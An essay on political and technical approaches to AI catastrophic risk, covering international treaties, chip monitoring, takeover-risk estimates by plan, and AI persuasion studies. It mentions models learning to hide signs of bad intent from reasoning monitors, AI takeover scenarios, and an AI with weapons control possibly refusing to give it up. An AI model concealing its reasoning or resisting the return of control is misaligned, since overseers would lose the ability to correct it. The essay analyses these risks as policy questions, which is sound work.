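Eliezer Yudkowsky takes almost the opposite view in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He thinks nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence, so governments must stop companies from building one. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on alignment for many years before it turned to campaigning.

He argues that how widely a law must apply depends on who could be harmed. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, the matter is between them and the company. If it harms bystanders, cities and countries can try different laws. A superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet, so a law protects nobody unless it applies everywhere. When politicians asked him about a national ban on new data centres, he told them that a superintelligence in another country could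 kill people just as easily. They later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules.

On this view, partial success is worth very little. Closing one of 20 identical coal plants removes a twentieth of their emissions, but Yudkowsky argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would only slightly delay everyone's death. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it on principle, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, other companies would buy the chips instead.

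Yudkowsky wants a treaty under which governments would gather the chips that train and run large AI models into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. If a country built a secret data centre and diplomacy failed, treaty members would destroy the data centre with conventional weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted such an agreement for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while people would keep access to today's AI applications.

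Yudkowsky denies that a ban would require worldwide tyranny, which is also a risk of Bostrom's proposals for a vulnerable world. He points out that some people in the 1940s and 1950s wrongly thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting nuclear weapons.

Nuclear non-proliferation is a weaker precedent for a ban on superintelligence than it looks. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, including four that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise as nuclear powers. The world has survived those exceptions because a country can own a bomb for decades without using it. If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, a ban would fail if even one country built it. But a ban that failed after 30 years would still have given researchers that long to learn how to build a safe system. His low opinion of partial measures therefore depends on people being unable to use that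 time well.

### Known measures, missing will

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, believes the world already knows enough to act. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), he claims that companies and governments are neglecting cheap measures that would reduce the risk from present and near-future systems. He does not claim that anyone can align a superintelligence.

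Segerie cites ratings by SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 35%. A company that copied all the best practices in the industry would have scored 59%. The 24-point gap is strong evidence for his argument, because each of those practices is already in use at some company. The remaining 41 points are weaker evidence, since they may include measures that nobody yet knows how to carry out.

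Segerie blames ignorance among the 100 to 1,000 people who matter most in AI policy. He estimates that most of them have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. In 2023, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and Segerie would prefer a ratio closer to one to one. Because he runs an organisation that does this kind of advocacy, he tells readers to discount his view.

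Some of his numbers exaggerate the problem. He reports that only one of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI used the word "takeover". A reader who used an AI model to search for the idea rather than the word found that 108 submissions (7%) raised loss of control or something similar.

Other estimates of progress may be too high. Segerie counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, and says the number doubles roughly every 5.5 months. But going from five to 40 in about 40 months means doubling about every 13 months. At that rate, half of Congress would have discussed the subject in about three years, rather than the 15 months implied by Segerie's rate.

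The most important numbers in the essay come from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) estimated the chance of an AI takeover depending on how hard the world tries to prevent one. Segerie also reports a later revision.

| Scenario | Effort | Risk, 2025 estimate | Risk, 2026 estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A | A strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown | 7% | 19% |
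| Plan D | Perhaps ten people in each company trying to add safeguards | 45% | 45% |
| Plan E | Almost no dedicated effort | 75% | – |

Under the original estimates, moving from Plan D to Plan A would remove (45 − 7)/45 ≈ 84% of the risk. The revised figure is (45 − 19)/45 ≈ 58%, and Segerie notes that an 84% reduction would require a nearly ideal Plan A. These are one forecaster's judgements, and the estimated risk under Plan A almost tripled within a year.

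Greenblatt also drew a different lesson from his original figures. He concluded that people should work mainly on Plans C and D, in which AI companies act without much help from governments. He and Segerie could accept the same risks and still disagree, because the table leaves out how likely anyone is to change the world's course. Suppose that the world is heading for Plan D, and that a campaign raises the chance of Plan A instead by one percentage point. That reduces the risk by

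0.01 × (45 − 19) = 0.26 percentage points.

Researchers who improved the safeguards under Plan D enough to cut its risk from 45% to 44% would achieve almost four times as much. Nobody knows which would take more money or effort.

### A treaty on the way to 2040

Greenblatt later helped to write the most detailed attempt to combine political and technical work, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. This nonprofit research group published the scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

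1. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips and locate nearly all the existing ones.
2. They move the chips into data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies go on training models there, under a limit on capability that rises at the same rate in both countries.
3. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts. They keep these systems in sealed data centres and set them to work on alignment.
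4. Around 2040, if they are confident that the problem is solved, they allow superintelligence.

The rest depends on the agreement at the start. Alexander says the authors simply assumed America would be wise, but had China and other countries behave as they normally would. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that it is still good to recommend the right policy to people who probably won't listen.

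Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs. He reports that individual authors gave Plan A a 3 to 15% chance of happening. Their analysis also gave the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. So the chance that the two countries make the deal and keep it in good order for a decade is between

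0.03 × 0.52 ≈ 1.6% and 0.15 × 0.52 ≈ 7.8%.

Friedman thinks the main difficulty is the bargain between the United States and China. Plan A gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which might persuade China to sign but might also lead the United States to refuse. China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

Whether a bargain is possible depends partly on how dangerous leaders think the race is. Suppose both governments expect that a race that avoids disaster would give America 70% of the benefits of AI and China 30%. If a deal would still carry a 10% chance of disaster, its total expected value is 90 out of 100.

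| Chance of disaster in a race | Value of racing to America | Value of racing to China | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| 5% | 66.5 | 28.5 | 95 |

In the first row, many ways of dividing the 90 leave both countries better off than racing, but none does in the second. This supports Segerie's view that conversations with officials matter, since they might move a government from the second row to the first. Friedman answers that Chinese leaders may understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control. A larger total also won't help if each government cares mostly about being ahead of the other, because they can't both be ahead.

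### Safeguards that wait for a law

DNA synthesis screening is a technical remedy that already exists but still needs political backing. Laboratories order DNA by sending a company the sequence they want. Screening software compares each order with the DNA of dangerous pathogens, and the company investigates any match before filling the order. The American government's AI Action Plan mentioned the measure in 2025, but Segerie says no country requires it. Companies with about 80% of the market have agreed to screen anyway, but someone who wants to make a pathogen can try the others.

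A company that screens has to pay for software and staff and turns away some customers, which puts it at a disadvantage to competitors that may not screen. A law requiring all of them to screen would remove that disadvantage. There is no evidence that a majority of voters would object, and probably few voters have heard of the idea.

AI developers are under similar pressure, with far more money at stake. Segerie quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and once thought that preventing harm from misaligned AI would take brilliant new insights. Shlegeris now thinks that about 40 fairly easy measures would deal with much of the problem, but expects companies to have the time and appetite for far fewer. (One reader recalled that he had near-human-level AI in mind, not superintelligence.)

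Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of bad intentions. Rewarding a model during training for reasoning that looks good is a basic mistake, because the model may learn to leave those signs out. According to Segerie, even Anthropic, the company with the best rating, has acknowledged doing this by accident more than once.

Companies can also hold back voluntarily. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Judging by the polls, most Americans would have approved, but nobody asked them, and Anthropic will not need their approval to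 start training in January.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the six-week delay to training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of its length. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that one company can do little to slow the whole field. The estimate doesn't cover whether Anthropic's next model will be safer, which was the purpose of the delay. Every leading company might prefer that they all wait, just as Hardin's herders would all gain from a limit on cows, but Anthropic can't make the others wait.

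### Counting the chips

A treaty on computing power also has technical requirements, because each government must be able to tell whether the other is cheating. One reply to Pace's post argued that nobody could enforce a ban on AI research, because nuclear weapons need large factories that inspectors can find, whereas computers are cheap and everywhere. Since then, the best models have come to depend on huge numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a power station produces. Companies built these data centres for commercial reasons, but they also make a treaty easier to enforce.

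Only a few companies design AI chips, and only a few factories make them. *AI 2040* estimates that investigators could locate 98.5% of existing chips, because they could use customer records and giant data centres are hard to hide. Monitoring equipment would then show each government what the other was doing with its chips. Alexander says this equipment would take one or two years to develop. Friedman cites the project's own assessment that much of the core work on inspection and monitoring had not started or was not on track. Both may be right, if the work would take two years but too few people are doing it. Friedman adds that each side would still have to trust the other's initial declarations, the inspectors and the equipment.

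The missing 1.5% becomes more important as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, then after six years the hidden chips could do

1.5% × 2^6 = 96%

of what all the world's AI chips could do at the start. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret programme of this size would need more than a decade to achieve a decisive breakthrough, and its plan would also slow research on algorithms. But the plan has a deadline for this reason, as well as because treaties tend to collapse.

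In an online discussion with the AI Futures Project, one critic wanted to go further and punish researchers who share new methods. One of the plan's authors was open to this if the political will appeared, but warned that it would make the risks harder for the public to assess. Another participant pointed out that secrecy would not stop either government from cheating. If officials in both countries knew of an algorithm that needed very few chips, either government could secretly run it. Even if both had signed in good faith, a treaty that relied on counting chips would then be almost worthless.

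### Whose intentions count?

An aligned system does what somebody intends, so someone must decide whose intentions count. Pace called this question an "enticing distraction" because people enjoy arguing about it and the answer is useless unless someone can solve alignment. A commenter replied that an AI aligned with a suicide cult would be a disaster for everyone else, and Pace conceded that he might be wrong.

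Some technical work can go ahead before political questions are settled. A method that makes a model report honestly on its own actions would be useful to Americans and Chinese, liberals and conservatives. But a company must decide whom a model obeys before selling it, and companies mostly decide this for themselves.

The choice has much larger consequences in *AI 2040*. While AIs work on alignment, people debate how far the AIs should follow government orders, the general will of humanity or their own search for moral truth. Around 2040, governments give the aligned AIs final control over things like nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep control of ordinary policy. In Alexander's example, someone attempts a coup and tries to launch the missiles for no reason, and the AI refuses.

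Most voters would probably want the system to refuse, but they would agree less about an order to strike first at a country that seemed about to attack. Engineers might be able to make a system follow a rule about such orders, but they can't work out from engineering alone what the rule should be. Giving a system control of weapons would also be much riskier than letting a central bank set interest rates, because a parliament can take back the bank's power, while the system might be able to refuse to give up the weapons.

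### Persuasion by machine

Plan A also relies on AI to create some of the political will it needs, in the hope that voters and politicians will consult trustworthy AI forecasters, which could convince them that the recommended policies will work. Segerie, however, expects AI to automate much of the research but not, by default, to speed up agreement, because he thinks consensus is a human process.

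AI is already very good at changing individual opinions. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are better evidence than survey answers because people had to give up money.

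Hidden persuasion seems to be much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

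By comparison, Segerie cites research in which a ten-minute doorstep conversation, one of the best methods human campaigners have, moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. That is roughly 4 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. The studies covered different issues, so the comparison is only approximate.

Open persuasion could therefore affect an election even if few people took part. If 5% of voters had a conversation that moved them by 21 points, the overall result would shift by

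0.05 × 21 ≈ 1 percentage point,

as much as eight weeks of covert argument with everyone. This assumes that the effect lasts until election day and that nobody argues the other side. In practice, opponents would use AI too, much as oil companies used advertising against Washington's carbon fee.

These experiments suggest that majority support for a costly remedy could be gained or lost. AI companies have an unusual advantage in influencing that support, because voters may ask a company's own chatbot whether the government should regulate the company.

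### What is left of the division

Dividing AI risk into technical and political problems lets policymakers and the AI industry each leave the work to the other. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes policymakers in Washington who think AI companies have their systems under control, and people in the industry who think regulation will fix the problem. It cites Google's chief executive, who called the risk of human extinction "actually pretty high" but expected humanity to rally to prevent it.

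A better division is between questions that experiments can answer and questions that people have to decide, though most problems in this debate involve both.

| Problem | What experiments can show | What people have to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous DNA orders | Whether the software catches them | Whether every company must use it |
| A treaty on AI training | Whether inspectors can detect a hidden project | How strict the limits are, and who may catch up |
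| Alignment | Whether a model does what its instructions require | Who gives the instructions |
| Persuasion | How far a chatbot moves opinion | What chatbots may argue for, and whether they must disclose it |

It is therefore a mistake to ask how much of the risk is technical and how much is political. The first and last figures in this table are Greenblatt's, and the two 40s are invented.

| | Little progress on alignment | Much progress on alignment |
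| --- | --- | --- |
| No international agreement | 45% | 40% |
| Strong international agreement | 40% | 19% |

Technical or political progress alone removes 5 points of risk, and both together remove 26. Whichever comes second appears to remove 21 points, so researchers and diplomats could each claim most of the credit. The real figures could be quite different, but there is good reason to expect this pattern. An agreement gives researchers more time, which reduces the risk only if they use it well, and they may not have enough time without an agreement.

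Pace's advice is still reasonable for a mathematician choosing what to work on. A researcher can test a new way of monitoring AI without waiting for Congress or China to act, and no vote can make a faulty method work. Technical research can also make political agreement easier to reach, since better monitoring equipment would make a treaty safer to sign. One reply to Pace's post cites Toby Ord's account of how the discovery that nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter" influenced Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev to reduce their arsenals.

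Research can help most by making safeguards cheaper. Segerie suggests a shared library of safety techniques that smaller companies and Chinese developers could easily adopt. If a safe model cost no more than an unsafe one and worked just as well, most companies would probably choose it without a law, as households chose solar panels once they were cheap. But if Yudkowsky is right, a single developer without safeguards could kill everyone, whereas a household without solar panels adds only a little to the world's emissions.
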